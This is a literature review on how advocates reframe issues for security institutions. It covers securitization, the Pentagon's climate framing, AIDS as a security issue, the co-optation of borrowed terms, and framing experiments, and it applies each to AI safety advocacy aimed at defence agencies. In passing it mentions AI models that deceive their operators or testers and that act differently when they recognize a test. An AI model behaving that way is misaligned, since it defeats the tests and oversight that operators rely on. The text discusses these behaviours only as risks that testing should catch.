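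Harnessing is more ambitious than stressing a value the audience holds, because it uses the audience's own word to support the speaker's conclusion. An AI safety advocate could use the commander's word "readiness" to argue for restraint, by saying that a unit is not ready for combat if it relies on a model that might act against its operators. Coy and colleagues warn that general audiences may reject a message that departs too far from what they already think, while a message that fits the dominant view too well may put off people who want deeper change.

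These studies provide more evidence of what the groups wrote than of what they achieved. Coy and colleagues collected 510 statements by 15 groups from 1990 to 2005 and said they were not trying to measure the statements' effect. *Framing Policy after 9/11* began from the premise that both Bush and the peace movement had won substantial public support, then looked for features that might explain that support. It is therefore open to Benford's charge of circularity.

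The groups kept control of their own diagnosis, but they had little access to decision-makers. Coy and colleagues point out that when Congress commissioned the Iraq Study Group in 2006 to review the war, every member came from the Washington establishment.

### Securitization

The peace groups wanted the government to treat fewer things as matters for the armed forces, but campaigners on climate change and AIDS wanted it to treat their own issues that way. The usual way to analyse such efforts is securitization theory, which *HIV/AIDS, security and ethics* (2012) traces mainly to Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

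*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) argues that calling something a security issue is a political act. A speaker claims that something valuable, such as a state or a people, faces a threat to its survival, and that ordinary procedures are too slow to deal with it. This claim is a securitizing move, and securitization succeeds when the relevant audience accepts it and therefore tolerates exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or limits on rights. Because those measures bypass normal debate, Buzan and his co-authors generally prefer to keep issues in ordinary politics.

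Much of what AI safety advocates say to defence agencies is not securitization. Asking for a better test in a contract involves no exceptional measures, although warning that humanity may permanently lose control of AI comes much closer to securitization.

### Climate change at the Pentagon

Daniel Deudney objected to this kind of argument early, in *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* (1990). He argued that military threats usually come from people who intend harm, whereas environmental damage is mostly a side effect of activities with other purposes, so institutions built for the first problem are poorly suited to the second. He also feared that appeals to national feeling would make it harder for countries to cooperate, and doubted that environmental decline would cause many wars between states.

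Deudney's point about intention applies directly to misalignment, which is also a harmful side effect. His point about unsuitable institutions applies less well, because a defence agency deploys AI models itself and can decide not to, whereas an army can do little to lower the world's emissions.

The best-known attempt to link climate and security is *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, a 2007 report from CNA, a research organization that works largely for the US Navy. In it, a board of 11 retired admirals and generals called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that drought, floods and food shortages would worsen existing conflicts in unstable regions. Their recommendations included a stronger American role in stabilizing the climate, help for poorer countries, more efficient use of energy by the military, and a study of the danger to bases from rising seas and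 extreme weather.

The phrase suited its audience because it didn't replace the threats they already recognized. An officer could accept that drought makes an insurgency worse without having an opinion on what causes the drought. In frame alignment theory, this was frame extension, and it emphasized the effects of climate change more than its cause.

The Pentagon took up the idea quickly. Its 2010 review of defence strategy called climate change an accelerant of instability, and the 2014 review used the term "threat multipliers". A 2016 directive made officials throughout the department responsible for adapting to climate change, but stabilizing the climate never became a military task. The department did try to save fuel, but it often justified this by pointing to the soldiers who died guarding fuel convoys.

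This pattern fits the prediction that a host institution keeps the parts that need no new diagnosis. Base commanders already know how to handle a flooded runway. But the Pentagon does not set national policy on emissions, so it could hardly have adopted that recommendation alone. A better test of the prediction would be a case where the host has the power to adopt the whole remedy, as a defence agency does when it decides whether to field a model.

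The vocabulary depended heavily on who was in office. The 2018 National Defense Strategy, under President Trump, did not mention climate change, although Congress had just required a report on the bases most at risk. Under President Biden, the Defense Department published a climate adaptation plan and an analysis of climate risk. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would no longer do climate work. The department cancelled climate research and told officials in a memo to remove climate change from mission statements and plans, but it allowed them to continue assessing the effects of weather on operations and making bases more resilient.

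Congress had already given that last activity some protection. In 2018 it passed a legal definition of "military installation resilience" that refers to extreme weather and changes in environmental conditions but does not use the words "climate change". The work did not depend on agreement about the cause, so it continued after climate change was officially rejected as the cause. A commander may still raise a sea wall, but the department has stopped funding research on how far the sea is likely to rise and why.

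The parallel for AI would be an agency that dropped "alignment" from its documents but kept its realistic tests. Once it stopped supporting research into how models acquire the wrong goals, it would have more trouble improving those tests.

It is difficult to say how much the CNA report contributed to this, because pressure in the same direction also came from Congress, the intelligence agencies and some damaging storms. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether security language makes ordinary people care more about climate change.

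### AIDS and the security of states

In January 2000 the UN Security Council debated AIDS, the first time it had devoted a meeting to a health issue. That July it passed Resolution 1308, which dealt mainly with the disease among peacekeepers. The heads of UNAIDS and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria later called HIV an extraordinary threat to national security, hoping to get more commitment from political leaders.

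Stefan Elbe, a political scientist at the University of Sussex, has argued both for and against treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue. In favour, he wrote that doing so could bring the international response closer to the scale of the pandemic. It could also enlist armed forces, whose members are at high risk of infection and help to spread the virus. The second reason is unusual because the armed forces would have to recognize that they are part of the problem. A defence agency that fields misaligned models would be in a similar position.

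Elbe's 2006 article *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* accepts that security language could raise awareness and money, but describes several harms. The language shifts the response from civil society towards military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It also ties help to the national interest. If a government is short of medicine and regards AIDS mainly as a threat to the state, it has a reason to treat soldiers and senior officials first, even when others are more ill. Calling the disease an overwhelming threat also undermines efforts to treat it as a normal illness and to reduce fear of people who have it.

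Misalignment has no patients whom a security response could stigmatize, but shifting work on it towards secretive organizations would create a different problem. If an intelligence agency finds that a model deceives its operators, it may classify the finding. The agency could then protect itself while other users of the model, and researchers who might fix the fault, learn nothing.

One response is to reserve security language for the clearest emergencies. In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider limiting it to fast-spreading diseases, because the measures it justifies can be draconian and because the word "security" loses its force when people use it loosely. This limit would exclude AIDS, which spreads slowly and has killed tens of millions of people. It would probably also exclude misalignment until an incident was under way, when it would be too late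 for the better tests that advocates want.

Elbe's article is an ethical argument about the dangers of securitizing AIDS, and it does not measure how many of them came about. Scholars disagree about whether anyone successfully securitized the disease. UN bodies never discussed it mainly as a security issue, which suggests that health officials kept control of how the problem was defined.

PEPFAR, the American programme that is the largest national effort on AIDS abroad, is weak evidence that the security argument raised money. President Bush announced it in 2003 largely as an act of mercy, and religious groups were among its strongest supporters. The State Department, not the Pentagon, coordinated it. It continued under presidents of both parties until the freeze on foreign aid in January 2025 disrupted it.

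### Control, independence and changes of leadership

| Case | Who controlled the diagnosis | Base outside the institution | After a change of leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor among nuclear strategists | The strategists | Yes, but her thinking changed anyway | The institution had adopted nothing |
| Disarmament groups in Austin | The groups, who disagreed about it | Yes | The institution had adopted nothing |
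| Peace groups after September 2001 | The groups | Yes | The institution had adopted nothing |
| Scientists and Soviet arms control | Scientists shaped it, and leaders decided when to use it | Yes for Western scientists, much less for Soviet ones | Treaties lasted for decades, but influence varied with the leader |
| Climate change at the Pentagon | Retired officers at first, then the department | Yes, among scientists and environmental groups | Officials removed the term in 2025, but work on resilient bases could continue |
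| AIDS | Mostly health officials | Yes, among health agencies and patients' groups | The main American programme survived until the disruption of 2025 |

Advocates in every case had some base outside the security institution, so independence alone can't explain why the results differed. Independence seems to matter most when an institution loses interest. University climate scientists could continue their work after the Pentagon cancelled its studies if other funders supported them. A group that tests AI models only on classified networks might have nowhere else to do its work.

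Advocates' control over the diagnosis appears to depend on how much the institution needs their explanation to act. Soviet leaders could not see why they should limit missile defences unless they understood how a shield might provoke the other side, but American base commanders could build sea walls without any theory of climate. The misalignment measures most likely to preserve the diagnosis are therefore those that make no sense without it. One example is a test that compares a model's conduct with and without signs of being watched, because a tester who doesn't know that models recognize tests has no reason to run it.

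The form in which an institution adopts a measure also affects how long it lasts. The ABM Treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, eleven years after the Soviet Union broke up. The Pentagon's climate vocabulary disappeared within months of a change of government because it depended largely on strategies, plans and directives that a new secretary could replace. Advocates who want testing for misalignment to last might do better to seek a routine clause in a statute than to get the word "alignment" into a defence strategy.

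## Studies that follow a borrowed term through documents

The Pentagon removed "climate change" from its plans within months. An institution can also keep a term for decades while the term's meaning changes, which is harder to notice. Some researchers study this by choosing a term that advocates introduced to an institution, collecting the documents that use it, and comparing its meaning in each.

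### How to track a term

Counting how often the term appears can be misleading. A defence department that used "alignment" five times in one strategy and 50 times in the next might now be using it mainly to argue for faster deployment. Researchers therefore code each document by asking the same questions about every one. Lombardo, Meier and Verloo (2012), in *Policymaking and Gender*, describe a method called critical frame analysis, in which the coder records the problem a document describes, the solution it offers, who is supposed to act, and any unstated assumptions. Researchers who applied the method to European gender equality policies found that many lacked a diagnosis or a remedy, or had a remedy that did not match the diagnosis. A defence document would have this last fault if it warned that AI models may deceive their testers but proposed better physical security for servers as the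 remedy.

Lombardo, Meier and Verloo (2009), in *The Discursive Politics of Gender Equality*, also offer terms for describing the results, distinguishing four things that can happen to a concept. The defence examples below are hypothetical.

| Fate | Change in meaning | "Equality" in gender policy | "Alignment" in a defence document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing | Freezes, at least for a time | The 1957 Treaty of Rome establishes equal pay for equal work | A standard defines alignment, and later editions copy the definition |
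| Shrinking | Narrows | Equality means only that the law does not discriminate | Alignment means only that a model follows orders |
| Stretching | Takes in more | Equality also covers race and class | Alignment also covers theft of the model by spies |
| Bending | Serves another goal | Equality becomes a way to increase economic growth | Alignment becomes a way to field AI before China does |

None of these is good or bad in itself. Stretching the meaning of equality to cover race may help women whom an older policy neglected, and fixing a definition preserves it whether it is good or poor.

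### From sharing care to flexible work

Maria Stratigaki, a Greek political scientist, studied how the European Union and its predecessor wrote about paid work and family life. *The Co-optation of Gender Concepts in EU policies* (Stratigaki 2003), an early version of an article published in 2004, covers official texts from 1974 to the first half of 2002, including binding directives, action programmes and policy papers. She examined what the texts implied about who should do the unpaid work at home, and what the drafters had left out. She also compared many of the European Commission's proposals with the versions that national governments adopted.

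Feminists in the 1970s argued that women could not compete equally for jobs while they did most of the housework and childcare. The first European equality programme, in 1982, accepted this and treated equal sharing of parental responsibilities as a precondition for equal treatment at work. The second programme, in 1986, made the same connection. National governments endorsed it but moved the reorganization of working time ahead of childcare and similar services, and limited those services to people who particularly needed them.

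In 1989 a charter of workers' rights introduced a different word, calling for measures to help men and women "reconcile their occupational and family obligations". Sharing care involves both partners, but a mother can reconcile her job with her family by going part-time while the father changes nothing. A policy of reconciliation could therefore succeed without changing the division of labour that feminists had identified as the cause of the problem.

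From 1993, officials also used "reconciliation" in employment policy, where they linked it to flexible jobs and lower unemployment. The concept had narrowed to how each person schedules their time, and then shifted towards the needs of the labour market.

Stratigaki calls this co-optation. She argues that the change was hard to resist because nobody had to reject the original idea, and advocates find it difficult to campaign against something that looks like their own demand. The institution can also use the demand as an alibi. *Gender Mainstreaming vs Positive Action* (Stratigaki, 2005) describes a similar case. The EU launched gender mainstreaming in 1996 to bring equality into all its policies, but opponents largely used it to neutralize positive action, meaning measures that directly favour women to correct an imbalance. A defence agency could do the same by declaring AI safety everybody's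 responsibility and closing the one office that studied misalignment.

In Stratigaki's chronology, officials used "reconciliation" in 1974 for an employment aim, separately from their equality aim, and the drafters of the 1989 charter borrowed it from a paper on family policy. The feminist word was "sharing", which officials replaced with "reconciliation". This chronology differs slightly from her presentation of reconciliation as a feminist concept that lost its meaning. It makes the case more relevant to AI safety advocates who agree to say "reliability", because they too are accepting a word that already had another meaning.

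The advocates gained access to money by using the language of employment instead of the language of sharing. The EU had no authority over family policy, and its social fund could pay for childcare in equality projects only as part of vocational training. A 1992 recommendation on childcare encouraged men to take part in caring for children. In 2002 governments set targets for 2010 of childcare places for at least 90% of children between three and school age and at least 33% of younger children. These targets measure the number of places rather than what fathers do, which is the kind of substitution that Warner and Havens expected for intangible goals.

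Within Stratigaki's period, the best chance of returning reconciliation to its link with equality came in 1999, when a new commissioner asked a former head of the European Women's Lobby to prepare the next equality programme. The draft mentioned reconciliation only a few times, in wording that favoured equality. The governments' version again linked it only to fighting unemployment. Yet in a June 2000 resolution, ministers had also envisaged a "new social contract on gender", with equality in private as well as public life. *Reclaiming a Feminist Vision* (McGlynn, 2001) opens with that passage.

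The aim of sharing care equally between men and women did eventually return, at least in part. A 2019 directive on work–life balance includes it and reserves two months of paid parental leave for each parent. Stratigaki's documents end in 2002, so they show a defeat. Documents running to 2019 might have shown a long delay instead.

### From civil rights to diversity

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. By the late 1980s, many personnel managers were writing about "diversity" instead. *Diversity rhetoric and the managerialization of law* (Edelman, Fuller and Mara-Drita, 2001) examines how articles in professional management journals defined diversity and why they recommended it. The articles broadened the term to include traits such as attitudes and communication styles alongside race and sex, and stressed that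 diversity was good for business. Under this definition, a manager could call a team of white men diverse because some were outgoing and others reserved.

Edelman and her colleagues call the mechanism the managerialization of law. Legal ideas take on managers' values as they move into organizations, because specialists have to explain the law to managers and make it attractive to them. Unlike in the European case, no one has to negotiate with the original advocates, and civil rights lawyers may not even have read the journals in which their idea was changing.

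Journals show how specialists talked about diversity, but not what happened to anyone's job. Plitmann (2022), in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard*, discusses this work alongside research on employers. She attributes to Edelman the view that firms adopt diversity programmes largely as window dressing, to gain legitimacy and protect themselves from liability. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tracked who held management jobs at firms over time. They found that after diversity training, the odds that managers were black women fell by an average of 7%. Mentoring did better, as did giving a task force or a manager responsibility for results. Dobbin and Kalev later argued that employers were sincere but had no idea what worked. Researchers can't use an article in a management journal to tell which explanation is right, because cynical and naive employers could both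 have followed its advice.

Plitmann thinks the idea of diversity was already weak before managers used it. In the 1978 *Bakke* case, the Supreme Court struck down a medical school's racial quota. Justice Powell wrote that universities could not consider race in admissions to correct society's past discrimination, but could consider it as one factor among several when seeking a varied student body. If Plitmann is right, managers who treated diversity as a mixture of backgrounds were following the legal concept faithfully.

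Part of this disagreement is about which baseline to use. Edelman and her co-authors compared diversity with civil rights law, whereas Plitmann compared it with the Supreme Court's own account of diversity. Anyone who tracks a term in AI policy will have to make the same choice. For example, Apollo Research defines reliability broadly, while an engineer might count only breakdowns. Whether the engineer has narrowed the concept or Apollo has broadened it depends on which definition is the baseline.

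The original advocates still had the 1964 Act, and workers could sue under it however their company described diversity. White women benefited more from diversity programmes than African Americans did. A return remained possible as long as regulators wanted one. Reviews of federal contractors improved the results until the Reagan administration reduced enforcement. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had required affirmative action from those contractors, but he could not revoke an act of Congress.

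### From molecular manufacturing to nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products one molecule at a time. He also warned that such machines might copy themselves out of control. Like today's AI safety advocates, the early advocates of nanotechnology expected a great deal from a technology and also feared it.

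Grodal and O'Mahony (2017), in *How does a grand challenge become displaced*, followed the American nanotechnology field from 1986 to 2005 to learn why groups that come together around an ambitious goal so often fall short of it. They traced how other goals displaced molecular manufacturing as more groups took up the nanotechnology label. The "duality" of mobilization in their title is that a difficult goal needs many people and a lot of money, but those who contribute want to continue their own work.

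The federal programme that President Clinton announced in 2000 defined nanotechnology by size, as work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which made the field easy to join. A chemist who made very small particles for sunscreen could qualify without any interest in molecular machines. Schummer and Baird (2004) observed in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* that some 15 years earlier people would have called the production of new materials at this scale synthetic chemistry or materials science.

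This kind of decoupling may protect one laboratory's research, but when hundreds of laboratories relabel old work, they change what the label means and who gets the money. An AI safety lab that calls its work "assurance" could likewise find its field made up mostly of firms that check for software bugs.

A less sinister explanation for what happened to molecular manufacturing is that many scientists thought it could not work. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms too, and so would be too fat and too sticky to place other atoms precisely. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers. If Smalley was right, the field had good reason to drop the idea. A study of documents cannot settle the chemistry, but it can show whether anyone examined the proposal before setting it aside.

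An earlier version of the nanotechnology act that Congress passed in 2003 requested a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's original idea. The final act instead requested a study of molecular "self-assembly", a process that chemists already used. The study committee examined Drexler's proposals anyway. It reported in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how well such systems would perform, and recommended funding experiments. By then the advocates had lost control of the word "nanotechnology", but they did get public investment in instruments for working at the atomic scale. Some of them later used the name "atomically precise manufacturing", and the Department of Energy funded a little research under that name.

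### Meanings and measures that held

Scholars have written far less about terms that kept their meaning. Lombardo and colleagues cite one partial example, Ole Elgström's study of gender in EU development policy. Advocates of gender equality had to compete with officials whose priority was economic growth. But once governments had approved a text on gender, even a non-binding resolution, advocates could refer back to it and ask for more.

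"Genocide" is a clearer case. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin published the term in 1944, and the United Nations defined it in a convention four years later. During the drafting, governments left out political groups and almost everything Lemkin had said about the destruction of a people's culture. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court repeats the convention's definition almost word for word, as do the statutes of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. People use the word much more loosely in politics, but this does not change what a prosecutor has to prove.

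Governments narrowed the concept before fixing it in a legal definition in 1948. The definition is short and binding, and courts have to apply it, which probably helped it last. That stability has also made it very hard to restore what governments left out. If AI safety advocates can influence only one document, this is a reason to choose the first one with a legal definition. A definition of loss of control that required a hostile outsider could exclude misalignment for decades.

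A measure can also survive when the reason for it changes. In 1983 the European Commission proposed three months of parental leave to promote equal treatment. When governments adopted a directive in 1996, they justified it as a way to reconcile work and family, but they kept the rule that one parent could not transfer the leave to the other. A father who didn't take his share lost it, so the rule still encouraged men to care for their children. The gain was small because the directive left pay to national law and brought considerable improvement in only three countries.

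Someone who coded only the directive's stated purpose would have recorded a loss and missed this rule. A defence regulation might similarly require a good test for deception while its preamble covered only faster adoption. Researchers should therefore code a document's requirements separately from its stated reasons.

### Problems with documents as evidence

Documents are much better evidence of changed wording than of changed intentions. In 1997 the Commission drafted employment guidelines that discussed part-time work, leave and childcare without mentioning men. Stratigaki considers this an oversight that revealed an assumption that only women needed such measures. Governments then added men to the text, which she attributes to their wish for a flexible labour market. Both readings are plausible. But if the omission and its correction both count as evidence of the same shift, it is hard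 to see what wording would have counted against it.

As Stratigaki points out, official texts are also compromises, and negotiators often make them ambiguous on purpose. In Sweden, which joined the EU in 1995, reconciliation of work and family included reserving part of parental leave for fathers. A Swedish official and a German employer could have supported the same sentence for opposite reasons.

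Coders bring their own assumptions to the texts they read. *Framing the Organisation of Intimacy as a Policy Problem* notes that Stratigaki and Duncan disagreed about which shifts in European family policy were important. Lombardo (2010), in *Discursive dynamics in gender equality politics*, suggests that feminist scholars can become trapped in dominant ideas of their own, including ideas about the merits of gradual change. A coder who thinks gradual change is worthless will see childcare targets as a defeat. An alignment researcher who codes defence documents will have similar blind spots. Independent reviewers who see the passages without dates or authors would help with this too.

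It is also difficult to show that the new vocabulary caused anything. Kaldewey (2017), in *The Grand Challenges Discourse*, asks whether a change in how scientists and policymakers talk only indicates a wider change or also contributes to it. European governments wanted flexible labour markets for economic reasons, and might have pursued them just as hard if every document had kept the word "sharing". People also continue to argue about what a text means after it is adopted. Tildesley and colleagues (2023) describe how officials who prefer the old arrangements resist equality policies during implementation, and how feminists inside organizations use the available rules and resources to push back. Little of this conflict may appear in the next official document.

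Researchers tend to choose terms they already know have changed. Suppose advocates introduce 20 terms into government. Ten keep their meaning, five disappear, and five change so much that scholars write articles about them. Someone who read only those articles would conclude that institutions almost always corrupt borrowed language, even though only five of the 20 terms changed. To avoid this, a researcher could list every recommendation that AI safety organizations made to a defence department in a given year, before learning what happened to any of them, and then follow the whole list through later AI policy documents.

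## Experiments on reframing and on the people who do it

Tracing a whole list of recommendations through an agency's documents would show which ones it adopted, but not whether their wording mattered. An experiment can show this because the researcher randomly assigns who reads which version. Psychologists have run many such experiments on political messages, mostly with members of the public. Others have studied whether people who adapt a description to suit an audience come to believe the adapted version.

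### Arguing from the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from values that its opponents hold. Feinberg and Willer began *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (2013) with research suggesting that American liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, while conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity. They found that environmental videos and newspaper articles were mostly about harm. So they recruited 308 people through Craigslist and gave each person a text about the damage people do to nature, a text about pollution and contamination, or a history of neckties.

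Conservatives who read about contamination scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read about damage, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Their attitudes no longer differed significantly from those of liberals.

Participants rated themselves from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), and their average was 3.06. The "conservative" attitudes in this result are estimates for somebody one standard deviation to the right of that average, at 4.38. That is barely past the middle of the scale, so the result may not hold for firm opponents.

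In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) extended the method to other issues, including the military budget. They gave 306 volunteers one of two versions of an article in favour of high military spending, which argued either that the armed forces unite the nation and make it great or that they help disadvantaged people overcome poverty and inequality. On a five-point scale, liberals who read about inequality supported the spending 0.52 points more than liberals who read about greatness. They were also more likely to see the military as reducing inequality, which partly explained their greater support.

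The liberals had therefore accepted the conclusion for a reason few generals would put first. If they later learned the military did little about inequality, they might well change their minds. Similarly, an official who supports deception tests because they will help field AI ahead of China loses that reason as soon as a test delays a deployment.

A borrowed value can also bring in an idea the advocate would dislike. One article, meant to win conservatives over to universal health care, argued that leaving people uninsured produces more "unclean, infected, and diseased Americans". Support for President Obama's health care law was 0.38 points higher among conservatives who read it than among those who read about health care as a right. But someone who campaigns for poor patients may not want to describe them as disgusting. Elbe had a similar worry that security language would stigmatize people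 with HIV.

One of the 2015 experiments also avoids the circularity that troubled Benford, because it measured resonance and support separately. Feinberg and Willer asked 261 university alumni how far an article on same-sex marriage resonated with their values, and also measured their support for such marriages. Conservatives found an article about loyal, patriotic gay couples more resonant than one about equal rights, and it left them more supportive. But liberals were 0.44 points less supportive after the patriotic article than after the one about equal rights. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that a message adapted to one audience may do worse with another that overhears it.

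### Replications

Later attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment that analysed answers from 705 American adults. Each person read a short environmental message about loyalty, authority or purity, or one with no added moral language. None of the moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives.

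The study found no benefit from the loyalty message, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a large one. Among people who read the plain message, intentions to conserve fell by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale for each step towards the conservative end of the political scale. The 95% confidence interval for the loyalty message's effect on this slope ran from 0.08 points steeper to 0.14 points shallower, and the latter would have removed nearly all of the gap between liberals and conservatives.

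Wolsko and colleagues' *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016) reported that messages about patriotism and civic duty reduced the political divide over conservation. Kim and colleagues report that an unpublished attempt in 2018 failed to reproduce its main findings. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) described two further studies, in which appeals to conservative values again did not bridge the divide. By contrast, *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) partly reproduced the original purity result with 699 Turkish speakers.

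The largest test was more favourable. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 climate messages and exercises in a sample of 31,324 Americans. Feinberg and Willer were among its many co-authors. A message about keeping America's natural treasures pure and sacred increased financial support for climate action, which included real donations, by 6 percentage points, or 0.21 standard deviations. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 56% of the time. Republicans responded about as strongly as the sample as a whole.

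The results of these studies are hard to reconcile because their control conditions differed. Goldwert and colleagues used a control group that received no message. Their result shows that the purity exercise worked, but not that the word "purity" was responsible, since participants also saw examples of what America could lose and wrote about them. Kim and colleagues changed only a few phrases in a short text, which isolated the wording better but may have made the difference too small to matter. For AI safety advocates, the examples in a briefing may therefore matter more than replacing "alignment" with "assurance".

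Researchers may also have guessed the audience's values wrongly. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tailored climate messages to the value that each participant ranked highest, instead of inferring it from their politics. They conclude that reframing works when it does not rest on incorrect assumptions. Advocates could easily make the same mistake about defence officials. A system-safety engineer and a counter-intelligence officer may vote the same way but worry about different things, so it would be sensible to ask them about their concerns before writing the briefing.

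### Experiments with national security as the frame

A few climate experiments have used a national security frame. In "A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change" (2012), Teresa Myers and colleagues surveyed 1,127 Americans whom they had sorted into six groups, from alarmed about climate change to dismissive of it. Each person read one news article about the risks of climate change to the environment, public health or national security, and about the benefits of acting. The health article was the most likely to produce hope. The security article seemed to anger some people who were already doubtful or dismissive.

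One possible reason is that these readers cared about national security and resented seeing somebody attach it to a cause they rejected. With six groups and three articles, each combination had only about 63 people on average, so the finding about anger is tentative. It still suggests a risk for advocates, because the officials who most need persuading about misalignment may be the ones who most dislike hearing it described as a security threat.

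An experiment by Hurst and Stern (2020), which Kim and colleagues describe, included security among several appeals to conservatives. The message warned that depending on fuel imported from countries linked to terrorism put America's national security at risk. Conservatives who read it became more supportive of moving away from fossil fuels than those who read about pollution and its harm to living things. But there was little evidence that they intended to behave differently or wanted to learn more.

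The security part of that message also changes the diagnosis. If the problem is dependence on hostile suppliers, drilling for more oil at home would solve it and leave the climate no better off. A briefing that blames deceptive AI mainly on foreign saboteurs has the same weakness. Measuring only support for the advocate's policy would miss this, so researchers would also need to ask participants what they think causes the problem and which other remedies they would accept.

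A patriotic message did better in the megastudy when the task was political. It presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life and conservation as a patriotic duty. In the control group, 41% of people wrote a letter to their representative, which the researchers then delivered. The patriotic message multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which would raise that share to about 47%. This analysis was exploratory, and the message was not among the most effective on the study's broader measures.

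Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath were more pessimistic in "Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy" (2016). In two survey experiments with a total of 1,675 people, they justified climate policy by citing its benefits to the economy, communities or health instead of the usual climate risks. Support hardly changed, but they did not test a security frame. Many Americans had also heard arguments about climate change for years, so reading one more paragraph may have been unlikely to change their minds. Misalignment is less familiar to most officials, so how they first hear about it could matter more.

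A military speaker might help even if military language does not. In a field experiment published in 2021 by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues, a month of online advertising increased Republicans' understanding of climate change by several percentage points in two congressional districts. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman and an evangelical climate scientist. They all appeared in the same campaign, so the experiment cannot show how much the general contributed. Kim and colleagues also cite two studies in which a conservative speaker had no measurable advantage with conservatives.

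### Experiments on AI risk

In "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout.

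This is mildly encouraging for advocates who mention sabotage and misalignment in the same briefing, since people can evidently add one AI worry without dropping another. But the experiments did not include a national security frame, and they measured worries rather than budget decisions. An official who worries about both dangers may still have enough money for only one programme.

Another set of experiments, reported in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, is relevant to the use of technical terms. In three studies with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 participants, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues gave American adults arguments against technologies such as crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. Moral arguments persuaded people, made them see the issue in more moral terms and left them less willing to compromise. Nonmoral arguments, such as those about cost, also persuaded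 people but made them see the issue in less moral terms.

The language of assurance is mostly nonmoral. If the result carries over, an official who hears misalignment described in terms of failure rates may well agree to act, but may also be more willing to accept a higher failure rate for a lower price or earlier delivery. That could help advocates who want a modest test requirement and need the contractor's cooperation. It would be a problem for advocates who think some models should stay out of service regardless of expense or delay, because they need the official to refuse such trades.

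Officials are harder to recruit than the public, but Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, has run survey experiments on military AI with officers at US war colleges. He varied features of the technology and its oversight, whereas a test of framing would vary how a briefing explains the danger. Researchers could give each officer a briefing that attributes the danger either to hostile tampering or to goals that a model acquired in training, and then ask the officer to divide a fixed budget between secure hardware and tests for deception. This would measure whether officers had understood the briefing's account of the cause, as well as whether it had persuaded them.

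### How a speaker comes to believe the message

In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes published "Saying is Believing", an experiment on how adapting a message affects the person who adapts it. Students read about a man whose behaviour could be interpreted in more than one way. Someone who never changes his mind, for instance, could be persistent or stubborn. The students then described the man to a listener who supposedly knew him and either liked or disliked him. They wrote more favourably for a listener who liked him.

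Later the students had to recall the original text as accurately as they could. Their memories had shifted towards their own descriptions, and so had their opinions of the man. The shift grew over about two weeks. Students who knew the listener's opinion but never wrote a description showed no such shift.

In "Audience-tuning effects on memory" (2005), Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and Stephan Groll investigated when this happens. Speakers' memories shifted when they learned that the listener had correctly identified the person from their description, but not when the listener had failed. In another experiment, German students adapted their descriptions for either a German or a Turkish listener, and only those who addressed a fellow German later misremembered. Trust in the listener's judgment of other people accounted for the difference. The researchers concluded that speakers change their minds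 when they feel they have reached a common view of the world with the listener, which the paper calls a shared reality.

The effect on memory also depends on why speakers adapt. In four further experiments, published in 2008, Echterhoff and colleagues led some speakers to adapt their descriptions to the listener in order to earn a reward, be polite, be entertaining or follow an obvious instruction. These speakers' memories shifted less than those of speakers who were trying to reach a shared understanding.

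The basic effect is better supported than the explanation for it. Other researchers now treat the 1978 design as a standard method, but much of the evidence about trust and motives comes from teams that share members. Repeated successes by the same people are weaker support than a large preregistered test by outsiders.

Most of the experiments also use a single listener. But an AI safety researcher may describe the same test result to a general as a reliability problem, to a donor as a catastrophic risk and to a colleague as misalignment. Pinelli and colleagues (2022) note that very few studies have looked at speakers with several audiences. They studied what people remember after addressing audiences with different opinions, when the speakers share a reality with only one of those audiences.

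### Tactical advocates and those who identify with the institution

These results apply to AI safety advocates only by inference, since the participants were describing a stranger and had no cause to defend. If the results carry over, advocates who say "assurance" only to win a contract should be fairly unlikely to persuade themselves, because they resemble the speakers who adapted for a reward. That would make decoupling more plausible than Cohn's experience among the nuclear strategists suggested.

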